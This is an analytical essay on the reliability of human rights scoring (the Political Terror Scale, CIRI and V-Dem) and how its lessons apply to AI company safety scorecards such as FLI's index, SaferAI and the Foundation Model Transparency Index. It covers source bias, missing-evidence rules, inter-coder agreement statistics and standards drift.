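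During the Cold War, a Security Council seat improved a country's State Department score relative to its Amnesty score, and the effect was larger for countries that voted with the United States more often. The median country did so 7% of the time, for an effect of about a quarter of a level on the five-level scale. Turkey, the closest ally in the sample, did so about 40% of the time, which would make the effect about 1.4 levels if it had held a seat in those years (it didn't). These figures are rough because they are scaled down from an estimate of 3.56 levels for a country that always voted with the United States, which none did, and they assume that the effect grows in proportion to how often a country voted that way. They suggest that the slant was serious for a few close allies at certain moments and small for most countries.

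In Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott (2010), *Government Distortion in Independently Owned Media* (revised 2013), the gap between the State Department and Amnesty scores still widens when an ally joins the Council, but neither score on its own changes by a statistically significant amount. The evidence that the gap widened is therefore stronger than the evidence that only the State Department's scores changed. Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott also checked whether allies treated people better while on the Council. They found no sign of it in Amnesty's scores, in measures of civil liberties and political rights, or in data on civil conflict.

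Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott found a similar pattern in the press. In five big American newspapers, a seat on the Council led to about 40% fewer articles on human rights abuses for a fairly close ally, such as Egypt or Ecuador, than for a country that seldom voted with the United States, such as Mali. The Guardian, a British newspaper, showed no such pattern. They attribute this to pressure from the Reagan administration, whose officials lobbied editors and tried to discredit unhelpful reporters. A coder who used American newspapers to check the State Department's account of Egypt might therefore have found that the two agreed and wrongly trusted the account.

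### Amnesty's incentives

Amnesty has its own reasons to distort. It depends on its reputation for accuracy, but it also needs attention, and it can't easily stay silent about a crackdown that the press is covering widely. Hill, Moore and Mukherjee (2013), in *Information Politics Versus Organizational Incentives*, expected Amnesty to exaggerate more when the press was pushing it to comment, and less in countries where many local rights groups could supply good information. Because exaggeration can't be observed directly, they used a statistical model that treats it as a hidden probability and estimates it together with the severity of the abuse. The results matched their expectations about when Amnesty is most likely to exaggerate, but they concluded that it rarely does. That is reassuring, although an estimate of something that can't be observed depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

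Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) studied how many background reports and press releases Amnesty published on 148 countries from 1986 to 2000. Worse abuses brought more publications, but so did a country's power, its media profile, American military aid and Amnesty's own earlier work there. A reader who counts publications will therefore get the wrong idea about where abuse is worst, even if everything Amnesty publishes about powerful countries is true.

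Agreement among several indices is weak evidence that they are accurate if they share sources. Clark and colleagues (2010), in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, point out that the two main databases, the PTS and CIRI, both rely on reports from Amnesty and the State Department. If both sources miss a massacre, both databases will miss it too, and a researcher who checks one against the other will wrongly conclude that the scores are accurate.

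### The State Department's reports on 2024

The State Department published its human rights reports for 2024 on 12 August 2025, almost six months after the legal deadline. Officials had largely completed them under President Biden, and the Trump administration revised and shortened them. The department said it had "streamlined" them and aligned them with the president's executive orders. According to the Congressional Research Service, the new versions have no dedicated discussion of several subjects that the law doesn't explicitly require, including fair trials, privacy, freedom of assembly and elections. Axios' *State Department releases scaled-back human rights reports* (2025) adds that many country reports no longer mention the rights of women and LGBTQ+ people. The administration also closed most offices of the bureau that edits the reports.

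Critics objected to the new content as well as the cuts. Bibbins Sedaca, in *What to know about the State Department's new Human Rights Reports*, describes complaints that the department played down abuses in some countries and exaggerated them in countries the administration had quarrelled with. CBS News' *State Dept. human rights reports scale back criticism of El Salvador* compares several of the reports with the previous year's.

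| Country | Report on 2023 | Report on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | Reports of arbitrary killings, disappearances, torture and life-threatening prisons | "No credible reports of significant human rights abuses" |
| Hungary | Serious government corruption and restrictions on the media | No credible reports of significant abuses |
| Israel, the West Bank and Gaza | Gave a death toll for the war that began in October 2023 | No death toll |
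| United Kingdom | (comparison year) | Situation "worsened", with serious restrictions on free expression |

El Salvador had meanwhile agreed to detain migrants deported by the United States. A country is unlikely to go from torture and disappearances to no significant abuses in a year, and the timing makes a political explanation more plausible. But the department still described killings, disappearances and torture in Libya, which had also made a deportation deal, so it didn't treat every partner this way.

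One might expect the PTS averages to show all this, and anyone can check. The Political Terror Scale's *2024 PTS Release* (2024) gives the number of reports on 2023 at each of the five levels, and the Political Terror Scale's next release does the same for 2024. In the second year coders put 65 State Department reports at level 1, 46 at level 2, 50 at level 3, 24 at level 4 and 13 at level 5. The average is therefore

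(65×1 + 46×2 + 50×3 + 24×4 + 13×5) ÷ 198 = 468 ÷ 198 ≈ 2.36.

| Reports by | Average for 2023 | Average for 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | 2.40 (194 reports) | 2.36 (198 reports) | −0.04 |
| Amnesty International | 2.67 (154 reports) | 2.65 (153 reports) | −0.02 |
| Human Rights Watch | 3.15 (105 reports) | 3.16 (104 reports) | +0.01 |

(The averages in different rows aren't comparable, because the organisations cover different countries. Human Rights Watch writes about only half as many places as the State Department, and few of them are peaceful.)

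The State Department's average improved by 0.04, about twice as much as Amnesty's, but both changes are tiny. Part of the 0.04 may come from a change in which places were scored. Coders scored four more State Department reports than the year before, and Niue, a small Pacific island, was one of the places added. Adding a single place at level 1 improves the average by about 0.007.

PTS scores stayed stable partly because the scale covers only physical abuse. The loss of the sections on fair trials and elections gave coders no reason to change a score, and neither did the harsher account of British speech laws. CIRIGHTS covers dozens of rights, so cuts to the reports could affect its scores much more.

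The scale is also coarse, so the department can cut half the examples from a report and soften the rest without moving the country from level 3, as long as what remains still fits that level.

An average over 198 reports also hides almost any change in one of them. If El Salvador's score had improved by three levels, the worldwide average would have moved by 0.015. A few undeserved improvements could also cancel out a few undeserved declines, and we would expect both from an administration that was kind to its friends and hard on its critics.

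So the averages rule out a collapse in the usefulness of the State Department's scores for physical abuse, but they can't show whether any particular country's score is still trustworthy. There is good reason to doubt El Salvador's, because PTS coders have nothing to score if a report contains no credible abuses. The effect of the missing death toll for Israel and Gaza is harder to judge. The PTS now scores Israel's own territory and the occupied territories separately, and the score for the occupied territories could stay the same without the death toll if the report still describes killing on a large scale.

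A better test would follow Qian and Yanagizawa and compare the State Department's score with Amnesty's for each country in both years. If the gap widened mainly for governments on good terms with the administration, that would be strong evidence of slant. Later years may be harder to study because in November 2025 the department reportedly told its diplomats to cover diversity policies, abortion and gender-transition surgery for children in the reports on 2025.

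### Sweden and the penalty for openness

A government can also get a bad score because it hides less than others. Eck and Fariss (2018), in *Ill Treatment and Torture in Sweden*, warn against comparing countries by the number of torture allegations against them. In Sweden a prisoner can complain, a lawyer can pass the complaint on, and a journalist can print it without fear. Under a dictatorship all three might be jailed for it. The number of allegations therefore depends on how easily people can make them as well as on how much torture there is.

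Suppose police in one country torture 60 people in a year, and an official ombudsman publishes every case. In a second country they torture 600, but only one case in twenty ever reaches a report, for a total of 30. CIRI's cut-off of fifty cases gives the first country a 0, the worst score, and the second a 1, although the second tortured ten times as many people. (For the same reason, a country can seem to get worse over time when monitors merely get better at finding out.)

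AI companies can also lose points for being candid. OpenAI told FLI that outsiders had finished testing a model only after a period of broad internal use. That gave reviewers a reason to mark OpenAI down, and a less candid company would have kept the information to itself. If raters penalize such answers too readily, companies will give fewer of them.

### What should silence score?

Coders need a missing-evidence rule for anything the sources don't mention. The PTS and SaferAI seem to use opposite rules. A PTS coder treats Kestria as having no disappearances if a report on it doesn't mention any, while SaferAI's researchers give a company 0% for outside audits if its safety framework doesn't mention them.

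The PTS and SaferAI both assume that anything a document doesn't mention doesn't exist. Because the PTS looks for abuses and SaferAI looks for safeguards, missing information improves the score of a government that has committed abuses but lowers the score of a company that hasn't put its safeguards in writing.

A scorecard that covers both safeguards and bad events can be wrong in both directions at once. FLI's index, for example, includes safeguards such as bug bounties and bad events such as serious incidents. A secretive company would tend to score too low on the items about safeguards and too high on the items about bad events, and its overall grade wouldn't show which error is larger.

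Haschke's codebook for the PTS has separate codes for why a score is missing. Code 88 means that there was no report on the country (the State Department, for example, doesn't publish one on the United States), and code 99 means that there was a report but the project never scored it, as with Andorra and Liechtenstein. A researcher can therefore tell an unexamined country from a peaceful one. But within a report, the PTS doesn't distinguish between "we looked for disappearances and found none" and no mention of disappearances, so both can lead to the same score. An explicit statement, such as the State Department's in 2019 that there were no reports of unlawful killings by the Danish government, is much better evidence than silence.

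There is a good argument for giving companies zero when they disclose nothing about a practice. A prisoner beaten by the police may be unable to tell anyone, but an AI company can easily publish a paragraph on its audit policy. The public bears part of the risk from the company's models and can't rely on safeguards it doesn't know about. A zero also encourages companies to disclose their practices, rather than rewarding silence as the benefit of the doubt would.

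This argument is convincing for things a company could safely publish, such as who can stop a release or whether outsiders test its models. It is weaker for security, where the details might help a thief. It also justifies a low mark only for openness, but a reader who sees "security: 0%" will probably think the company leaves its model weights unprotected. The score doesn't show whether the company needs to build safeguards or describe the ones it already has.

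### Who writes the evidence about AI companies?

Few people would trust a PTS score for Egypt based on the Egyptian interior ministry's account of itself. Raters of AI companies often have to rely on similar accounts, since the companies write most of the evidence about themselves and FLI has to accept it without verifying it.

Selective reporting may be a greater danger than outright lies. Qian and Yanagizawa assume that newspapers avoid printing facts they know to be false, because getting caught would hurt them, and instead distort the news by choosing which true stories to run. The same is probably true of AI companies, because an employee could expose a false claim about safety testing and outsiders can rerun some tests on a public model. But a company could report the four tests its model passed and omit a fifth that it failed without saying anything false. Raters should worry most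 about claims that outsiders can't check, especially those about security and about models that the company uses only internally.

FLI's questionnaire adds another gap, because Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it for the July 2026 edition.

| | Companies | Average FLI score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 5 | 1.83 | 0.88 to 2.66 |
| Did not answer | 4 | 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.87 |

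Every company that answered finished above every company that didn't. If answering had nothing to do with the grade, the chance of this split would be 1 in 126. The answers may have raised the grades by giving reviewers evidence of good practices they would otherwise have missed. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to fill in a long form about it. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. The closest pair suggests that answering doesn't help much on its own. Z.ai answered and got 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud, another Chinese company, didn't answer and got 0.87. But one pair isn't enough to be sure, since nobody knows what Z.ai would have scored if it hadn't answered.

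Press investigations and whistleblowers can correct a company's account, but they reveal far more about some companies than others. Reporters who write in English and know people in San Francisco will hear more about OpenAI and Anthropic than about DeepSeek. As Ron and colleagues found with Amnesty, a high profile brings more coverage even when conduct is no worse. More coverage could lower a company's grade by putting more scandals on the record, or raise it by providing more confirmation that safeguards exist.

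Chinese companies are also hard to compare with others because they may do things the law requires without announcing a policy. FLI gave its reviewers notes on Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer. The notes should stop reviewers from reading too much into a missing policy, but a law that requires a safety test is no evidence that Alibaba Cloud ran a good one, just as a country that ratifies a treaty may not obey it.

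### From the worst case to the best

A rater can score a company twice instead of choosing one rule for missing information. The first time, every unknown item gets the worst possible score, and the second time it gets the best. If the known items are right, the true score must lie between the two.

Take three invented companies and a scorecard of ten safety practices, each worth 10%.

| Company | In place | Not in place | Unknown | Silence counts as zero | Unknown items left out | Worst to best |
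|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 5 | 3 | 2 | 50% | 63% | 50–70% |
| Birch | 4 | 0 | 6 | 40% | 100% | 40–100% |
| Cedar | 2 | 7 | 1 | 20% | 22% | 20–30% |

Larch ranks first if the rater scores undisclosed items as zero. If the rater instead leaves those items out and averages the rest, Birch ranks first with a perfect score, because it disclosed only the things it does well. The ranges show that both companies beat Cedar whatever the missing facts turn out to be, but we can't yet tell which of the two is better.

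If Birch proves that three more of the practices are in place, its range becomes 70–100%, and Larch can at best tie with it. A range therefore still gives a company a reason to disclose, without implying that the company lacks safeguards it may well have.

However, a range that accounts for unknown answers can be too wide to be of much use. The 17% average that Wang and colleagues gave for protecting model weights came from three indicators for each of sixteen companies, or 48 answers, so they found good public evidence for about eight. The other 40 count as unknown. In the best case, all sixteen companies protect their weights perfectly and hardly mention it, so the range is 17% to 100%. That shows almost nothing except that outsiders know very little about AI companies' security.

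Even these ranges depend on the companies describing their practices accurately. Suppose the only evidence for three of Larch's five practices is Larch's own statements, and a stricter rater moves those three to the unknown column. Larch's range then widens from 50–70% to 20–70%, and its lead over Cedar is no longer certain.

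## Would a second rater give the same grade?

The two coders who read Kestria's report initially gave different scores, a 3 and a 2, although they had read the same eight sentences. If coders disagree often, a score depends partly on who read the file, and a small gap between two countries or companies may mean nothing. Researchers check for this by having two coders score the same evidence separately, then comparing the scores before the coders discuss them.

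The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which both coders gave the same score. It can greatly overstate the coders' reliability when nearly every item gets the same score, as happens with companies that do badly.

### Agreement beyond chance

In a hypothetical example, two coders judge a company on a scorecard of 100 yes-or-no items. The company does few of the things listed, and each coder marks 85 items "not met" and 15 "met". They agree on 80 of the 100.

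| | Second coder: met | Second coder: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: met | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| First coder: not met | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The coders' 80% agreement is only 5.5 percentage points higher than chance would produce. If both had assigned their 15 "met" marks at random, they would have both marked an item "not met" 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85) and "met" 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15), for a total agreement of 74.5%.

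Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It takes the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.22.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.22 is poor. At least one coder gave the company credit on 25 items, but both gave credit on only five of those. Their lists of what the company does right would therefore be very different. Both coders would still give it a total of 15%, so comparing their totals would show no disagreement.

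If each coder had instead marked 50 of the 100 items "met" and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.60.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) is a similar measure. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and for the invented company it also comes to about 0.22. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of coders, allows for missing scores, and can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. On a five-level scale, for example, it can treat scores of 2 and 3 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 5 and 3.

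### The record of the rights coders

According to Haschke's codebook, PTS coders match about 80% of the time. That is the same rate as the invented company's, but it is much harder to reach by chance, because the PTS has five levels and countries are spread across all of them. Two coders who assigned levels at random, in the same proportions as the actual scores for the State Department's reports on 2024, would match only about 24% of the time, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.74.

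The disagreements are also small. Wood and Gibney say when the main coders differ, they almost always differ by a single level. If every mismatch were a single level, an alpha that penalises the square of each gap would be about 0.93.

Wood and Gibney report a reliability above 0.85 among the main coders for the five years before their 2010 article, with a third coder needed only once or twice a year. CIRI's creators reported 0.94 for 2004. The scales differ, and the statistics may too, so the higher figure doesn't show that CIRI's coders were more careful.

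The PTS has had unusually stable staff, which helps keep its grades consistent. Mark Gibney has been one of its main coders since 1984. But people who work together for decades can also pick up the same habits, and a newcomer using the same codebook might not share them.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a score is accurate. If the State Department's report on El Salvador is wrong, two coders working from it can agree on the same wrong score. Marquardt and Pemstein (2017) point out in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data* that experts, too, will reliably agree if they all make the same mistake. They add that the obvious precaution, choosing experts who are unbiased or at least biased in different ways, is hard to carry out and check.

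### When two reliable indices disagree

PTS and CIRI coders read largely the same reports, and both projects report high reliability. Wood and Gibney compared the two projects' scores in 3,771 cases, each covering one country in one year. They converted both scales to run from 0 (least abuse) to 1 (most) and used the worse of the two PTS scores in each case.

| Gap between PTS and CIRI on the 0–1 scale | Share of cases |
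|---|---|
| None | about 33% |
| 0.125 | about 40% |
| 0.25 or more (at least one PTS level) | about 27% |
| 0.5 or more (at least two PTS levels, included in the row above) | about 1.5% |

The 0.125 gaps matter little, because four of CIRI's nine possible totals fall between the PTS's five levels and can never match one exactly. But in more than a quarter of cases, the two indices differed by at least a full PTS level.

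PTS and CIRI sometimes scored the same country very differently. For 1991, the United Kingdom got the best possible PTS score, while CIRI's total put it level with Uganda and Bangladesh. For 1998, Ethiopia got the worst possible PTS score, but CIRI placed it alongside Honduras, Jordan and Bhutan. Ethiopia was holding more than 10,000 political prisoners and had expelled more than 40,000 people in brutal conditions. PTS coders counted the expulsions as abuse. CIRI gave Ethiopia the worst mark for political imprisonment, but its total stayed moderate because the government had killed or abducted few people that year.

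PTS and CIRI graded Guatemala differently in 2005, partly because of how CIRI defined disappearances. The State Department reported that police had taken part in kidnappings, and PTS coders counted them. Under CIRI's rules, "typical" kidnappings did not count as disappearances, so its coders recorded none.

A second CIRI coder would probably have left out the kidnappings too, because CIRI's rules excluded them. Reliability statistics measure whether coders apply a project's rules in the same way, so they can't detect disagreements that arise because the PTS and CIRI have different rules. Wood and Gibney run the PTS, so it is unsurprising that they think it handles these cases better, but the gaps are the same size whether or not they are right.

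Cope, Crabtree and Fariss (2019), in *Patterns of disagreement in indicators of state repression*, compared CIRI with V-Dem on individual rights and found unexpectedly large disagreements, which varied across countries and over time. They advise researchers to think carefully before substituting one for the other. V-Dem relies on experts' own knowledge rather than the annual reports, so the two indices differ in their evidence as well as their rules. A researcher who finds that a policy reduces repression according to one index should probably check whether the result holds with the other.

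### How V-Dem adjusts for strict and careless experts

V-Dem's experts do not work from a common text, so they disagree more than PTS coders do. Marquardt and Pemstein examined one V-Dem question, on how free each country's citizens were from political killings by the state in every year since 1900. The 1,048 experts answered on a scale from 1 (systematic killings, typically approved by top leaders) to 5 (none).

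The experts were unanimous about the Holocaust and about Germany today. They disagreed so much about Turkey and Russia that in many years the margin of error around the average answer covered the whole scale. One expert on Russia rated the country freer from political killings under Stalin than at any other time in its record.

An average gives that expert the same weight as everyone else. Averaging also works only if all experts mean the same thing by "occasional" killings, but someone who studies a violent country may call "occasional" what a specialist on a peaceful one would call "frequent". V-Dem addresses these problems in several ways.

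The first is having five or more experts, most of them living in the country. This is because one expert's answer could be eccentric, and if there were only two experts, nobody could tell whose answer was the eccentric one.

A statistical model then treats the real level of freedom from killing as a hidden number, *z*, which each expert sees imperfectly. Each expert also has personal cut-offs that decide when a 3 becomes a 4. In one of the versions that Marquardt and Pemstein test, the probability that expert *r* gives answer *k* is

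Φ(τ<sub>r,k</sub> − β<sub>r</sub>z) − Φ(τ<sub>r,k−1</sub> − β<sub>r</sub>z).

Here τ<sub>r,k</sub> is the expert's cut-off between answer *k* and the next one up, β<sub>r</sub> is the expert's reliability, and Φ is the standard normal curve, which converts a distance into a probability.

Suppose a country's true value is 0.2 and two experts both have a reliability of 1. The lenient one switches from 3 to 4 at a value of 0, and the strict one at 0.7. The lenient expert then has a 58% chance of answering 4 or 5, and the strict one a 31% chance. Once the model has estimated these cut-offs, it can treat a 3 from the strict expert and a 4 from the lenient one as roughly the same opinion.

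If an expert's reliability, β<sub>r</sub>, is close to zero, their answers barely depend on what happened, so the model gives them almost no weight. The Russia expert who thought well of Stalin's record gets a low β<sub>r</sub> and loses most of their influence.

The model can only tell whether low marks reflect a strict expert or a bad record if experts rate some of the same countries. If one person rates only Russia and another rates only Canada, Russia's lower marks could be due to killings there or to a stricter rater. V-Dem therefore asks many experts to rate a second country over the whole period, and others to rate several countries for a single year. The average expert on this question rated about two countries, so there is still little overlap. Where there isn't enough, the model assumes that an expert's cut-offs resemble those of other specialists on the same country.

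Anchoring vignettes supply some of the missing overlap. Experts read short descriptions of invented cases and rate them on the usual scale. A vignette might describe a country where police killed two opposition organisers during the year, the president condemned the killings and prosecutors charged the officers. An expert on Russia and an expert on Canada know the same facts about this country, so if one answers 3 and the other 4, they are probably using the scale differently.

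V-Dem also publishes a range around each estimate, which is wider the more experts still disagree after these adjustments. The Human Rights Measurement Initiative, a New Zealand-based project that surveys human rights practitioners about their own countries, publishes uncertainty ranges around its scores for civil and political rights too. If two countries' ranges overlap a lot, their ranking is weak evidence that one has a better record than the other.

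Marquardt and Pemstein tested this approach on simulated data, for which they had chosen the true values. The models beat plain averages when experts differed in strictness and reliability, and did about as well when they didn't. The six versions they tried on the real data gave similar results, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

The main weakness is the assumption that experts are right on average once the model has allowed for their different cut-offs. The model reduces the influence of an expert who disagrees with everyone else, whether that expert is careless or is the only one who has heard about the killings.

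### A strict reviewer on FLI's panel

The Future of Life Institute takes a plain average of its reviewers' grades, a method V-Dem abandoned. The reviewers are given a grading scale with absolute standards, but each decides how much weight to give each indicator, and not every reviewer grades every domain.

Two reviewers can therefore agree on every fact about a company and still give it different grades. In the domain on current harms, one might care most about safety benchmarks and the other about lawsuits over users' deaths. Their disagreement affects the average just as a mistake would, even though neither of them has made one.

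To calculate the effect of one strict reviewer, suppose three reviewers agree on the grades of three invented companies in one domain. A fourth reviewer sees the same differences between the companies but grades each a full letter lower where possible.

| Company | Each of the first three | Fourth reviewer | Average of three | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | C+ (2.3) | D+ (1.3) | 2.30, C+ | 2.05, C |
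| Rowan | C (2.0) | D (1.0) | 2.00, C | 1.75, C- |
| Hazel | F (0) | F (0) | 0, F | 0, F |

Every company above the lowest grade drops by one grade, although nobody has learned anything new about them. The order stays the same, but the gap between the best company and the worst shrinks slightly because Hazel already has the lowest grade.

The fourth reviewer lowers Alder's and Rowan's domain scores by 0.25, and their overall scores by a sixth of that, or about 0.04. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 in July 2026, so one reviewer like this in one domain would be enough to account for its C.

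Comparisons between domains are more vulnerable than comparisons between companies. FLI calls existential safety the weakest domain across the industry, but different reviewers may have graded different domains, and the ones who graded this domain may simply be harder to please. One strict reviewer out of four couldn't explain the whole difference. Anthropic got a D+ there and at least a C+ everywhere else, a gap of at least 0.6, while the fourth reviewer in the example costs a company 0.25. A whole group of stricter reviewers could explain it, and the published averages can't rule that out. (FLI's own findings about the lack of credible plans for controlling advanced AI are better evidence that the domain is weak.)

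Z.ai (0.88) ranks just above Alibaba Cloud (0.87). If four reviewers graded each domain, a one-step increase from one of them in one domain, such as from a D- to a D, would have raised Alibaba Cloud's overall score by 0.3 ÷ 4 ÷ 6 = 0.0125, probably enough to swap the two companies. Even if all seven reviewers graded every domain, the same change would have closed most of the gap.

The domain grades make the order look even more arbitrary. The two companies have the same letter in five domains, and Alibaba Cloud is ahead in the sixth, governance and accountability, with a D- to Z.ai's F. Z.ai must have made up the difference in decimals that the letters don't show. Calling this a tie would be more sensible.

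Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is much more solid. It averages 0.38 per domain, and a step on the letter scale is usually worth 0.3 or 0.4. If every reviewer had graded OpenAI one step higher in every domain, OpenAI would have roughly caught up.

FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C in a domain means that everyone gave a C or that half the panel gave an A and half an F. Confidentiality helps reviewers who want to criticise companies that fund their field or employ their former students. But FLI could publish the highest and lowest grade for each company in each domain without naming the reviewers. It could also correct for differences in strictness between reviewers more easily than V-Dem can, because everyone who grades a domain sees the same nine companies. To compare strictness across domains, it would need reviewers who grade several of them, or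 an anchoring vignette about an invented company.

### One scorer or two?

SaferAI's raters work from a much more detailed rulebook than FLI's reviewers, but they didn't score independently. One researcher proposed each mark and two others reviewed it. Stelling and colleagues say they continued until disagreements were minimal.

This kind of review probably catches slips and inconsistencies, but it is weaker than independent double coding. A reviewer who sees a mark of 50% beside a page of reasons will often accept it, even if they would have given 25% on their own. Agreement after review also shows little about how ambiguous the criteria were to begin with. The team's description of its method doesn't include a rate of agreement.

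A company that matched the best existing practice would score 75% on governance, compared with 39% to 54% on the other three groups of criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries. That is plausible, but governance also had a different first scorer, who may have been more generous, and the reviewers checked for consistency between companies rather than between groups of criteria. This should affect the ranking of companies less, because all twelve had the same first scorer on any given criterion.

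A few changed marks could still reverse small differences in the totals. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving one mark from 25% to 50% would raise a company's total by about 0.4 percentage points. Three such changes would be enough to reverse Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between those two marks isn't always sharp.

SaferAI partly makes up for this by publishing its reasons for all 780 marks. Anyone who doubts Meta's mark for monitoring can read the quotation behind it and decide whether Meta deserves a lower one. An outsider could even do the missing test by scoring a random hundred of the items without looking at SaferAI's marks, then comparing the two sets. Nobody outside the panel can do this with FLI's grades.

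The Foundation Model Transparency Index does use independent double coding. For the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), two researchers separately scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores, with a kappa of 0.67. The companies then had two weeks to respond to their scores. Agreement was almost the same in 2024, at 85.3%. For 2025, Wan and colleagues report 89.4% agreement on 1,300 scores. The 2025 rate gives a kappa of about 0.78 if both scorers marked about 41% of the items as met, in line with the average result.

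| Scorecard | Agreement between independent coders | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Political Terror Scale | about 80% | about 0.74 (estimate) |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 | 85.2% | 0.67 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | 89.4% | about 0.78 (estimate) |
| White House commitments study | 75.6% | about 0.5 (estimate) |
| SaferAI ratings | no independent double coding | none |
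| FLI AI Safety Index | individual grades confidential | none |

The White House figure is the lowest, perhaps because the commitments were so vague.

An overall agreement rate can hide poor agreement on individual companies. If the transparency index's scorers had agreed on exactly 89.4% of xAI's items, and each had given it 14 points, their kappa for xAI would be only 0.56. For IBM, with 95 points, the same rate would give a kappa slightly below zero, because IBM missed only about five items and two scorers who disagreed on ten or eleven couldn't have agreed on which five. A scorecard should report agreement for the worst and best companies if readers are to trust its verdicts on them.

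### Language models as coders

Language models could make double coding very cheap. A project that can barely pay two people to read 200 country reports could have ten models read them all in an afternoon. Recent studies suggest that models can do some coding about as well as people, but that results depend heavily on the task and the model.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) tested 46 models on 150 invented but realistic interview transcripts like those aid organisations collect. The models sorted what people said into predefined categories, and the researchers compared the results with a reference set of human codes. Several models were about as reliable as experienced human coders, especially when given structured instructions and set to reason before answering.

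The models varied more when people expressed a need indirectly or when it fell outside the categories. They also varied in recognising concerns about physical safety and discrimination. This is worrying for human rights work, because a frightened witness may say only that a neighbour "went away" after the soldiers came. The paper concludes that models can let aid organisations analyse much more, but shouldn't replace human judgment.

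*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), a study from Japan's AI Safety Institute, comes closer to the work of the AI scorecards. It used five models to compare AI safety policy documents, including the Biden administration's executive order on AI and Singapore's research priorities. For each of 15 subjects, such as security or incident reporting, a model summarised what two documents said and scored their similarity from 0 to 5. Three human experts scored two of the document pairs.

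The human experts mostly gave similar scores. The models' scores differed from the experts' by an average of 1 to 2 points. Two people picking numbers from 0 to 5 at random would differ by about 1.9 points on average, so a model at the top of that range would have done no better than guessing. Switching models also changed the average gap more than switching experts did, by up to 0.7 points compared with about 0.3.

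This probably makes models look worse, relative to people, than they are. The experts saw machine-written summaries of the documents before scoring, which may have made their scores more alike. The five models were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and some were small. Stronger models are now available. But the test was also too easy in one way, because a single model had already extracted the relevant passages from every document and the five models only had to compare them. A coder who rates a company also has to find the passages.

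Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote. That should help with errors that only one model makes. It won't help if all the models misread a phrase in the same way, which is quite possible when they were trained on much the same text. Running one model twice is an even weaker check, since the model may repeat its mistakes, giving a kappa close to 1.

A model may also fail to follow the PTS rule that coders must use only what is in the report. It was trained on years of news about El Salvador, and an instruction to ignore that news doesn't erase it. A project could test for this by giving the model the same report twice, once with the real names and once with every name changed. If El Salvador gets a 3 and an invented country with an identical report gets a 1, the model is using the country's reputation to set the score.

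## Can this year's grade be compared with last year's?

The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a C+ in December 2025 and a C in July 2026. The grade could have dropped because the reviewers became stricter, even if OpenAI's conduct stayed the same, though most readers would conclude that the company had become less careful. Standards drift is a change over time in how strictly raters judge the same conduct. Human rights scholars have argued for more than a decade about how much of it there is in their data.

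### Thirty-five years without improvement

*Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss, 2014) plotted the yearly world averages of the PTS and CIRI scores, which had both stayed roughly level for about 35 years. This was odd because over the same period more countries held democratic elections, human rights norms spread and monitoring improved. Either these changes did little for people in police custody, or the scores did not reflect an improvement that had taken place.

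Clark and Sikkink questioned the scores in the 2013 version of *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*. They described a "human rights information paradox", in which campaigners make the world look worse by getting better at uncovering abuse. Fariss developed this idea into a theory of why monitors become stricter. He thinks they look harder for abuse, look in more places, and count more acts as abuse.

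The State Department's reports on Guatemala show how much harder monitors now look.

| Report on | CIRI torture score | Words in the whole report | Words in the torture section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Frequent (0) | 3,930 | 329 |
| 1991 | Some (1) | 5,768 | 562 |
| 2001 | Frequent (0) | 32,064 | 3,669 |

Guatemala got the same torture score for 1981, in the middle of a civil war, as for 2001, five years after the war ended. Police and soldiers may have tortured just as many people in 2001. But the 2001 report's section on torture was also eleven times as long, at 3,669 words, and a coder is more likely to find the word "frequent", or enough cases to justify it, in a longer section.

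Monitors look in more places because Amnesty and the State Department rely on local rights groups, which have become more numerous and effective, especially since the Cold War. They also count more acts. Amnesty concentrated on political prisoners in the 1960s and 1970s and did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents had been making opponents disappear for years. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously classed as "inhuman and degrading treatment".

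### Letting the cut-points move

Fariss tested his theory with a latent variable model, which uses several imperfect indicators to estimate something that can't be observed directly. His model resembles V-Dem's, except that the cut-offs vary by year instead of by expert.

In his model, country *i* in year *t* has a true level of respect for rights, θ<sub>it</sub>, which is higher when the government behaves better. The probability that the country gets score *k* on indicator *j* is

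F(α<sub>t,j,k</sub> − β<sub>j</sub>θ<sub>it</sub>) − F(α<sub>t,j,k−1</sub> − β<sub>j</sub>θ<sub>it</sub>).

F is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. β<sub>j</sub> measures how closely the indicator follows the true level, and α<sub>t,j,k</sub> is the cut-point between score *k* and the next one up. The subscript *t* on α was new, since earlier models used the same cut-points for every year.

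Fariss used thirteen indicators, and only eight have that *t*, which lets their cut-points change from year to year. These eight come from annual human rights reports and are the two PTS scores, four CIRI indicators and two torture scales. The other five have fixed cut-points and record whether something extreme happened in a country that year, such as a genocide, a massacre by government forces or a political execution.

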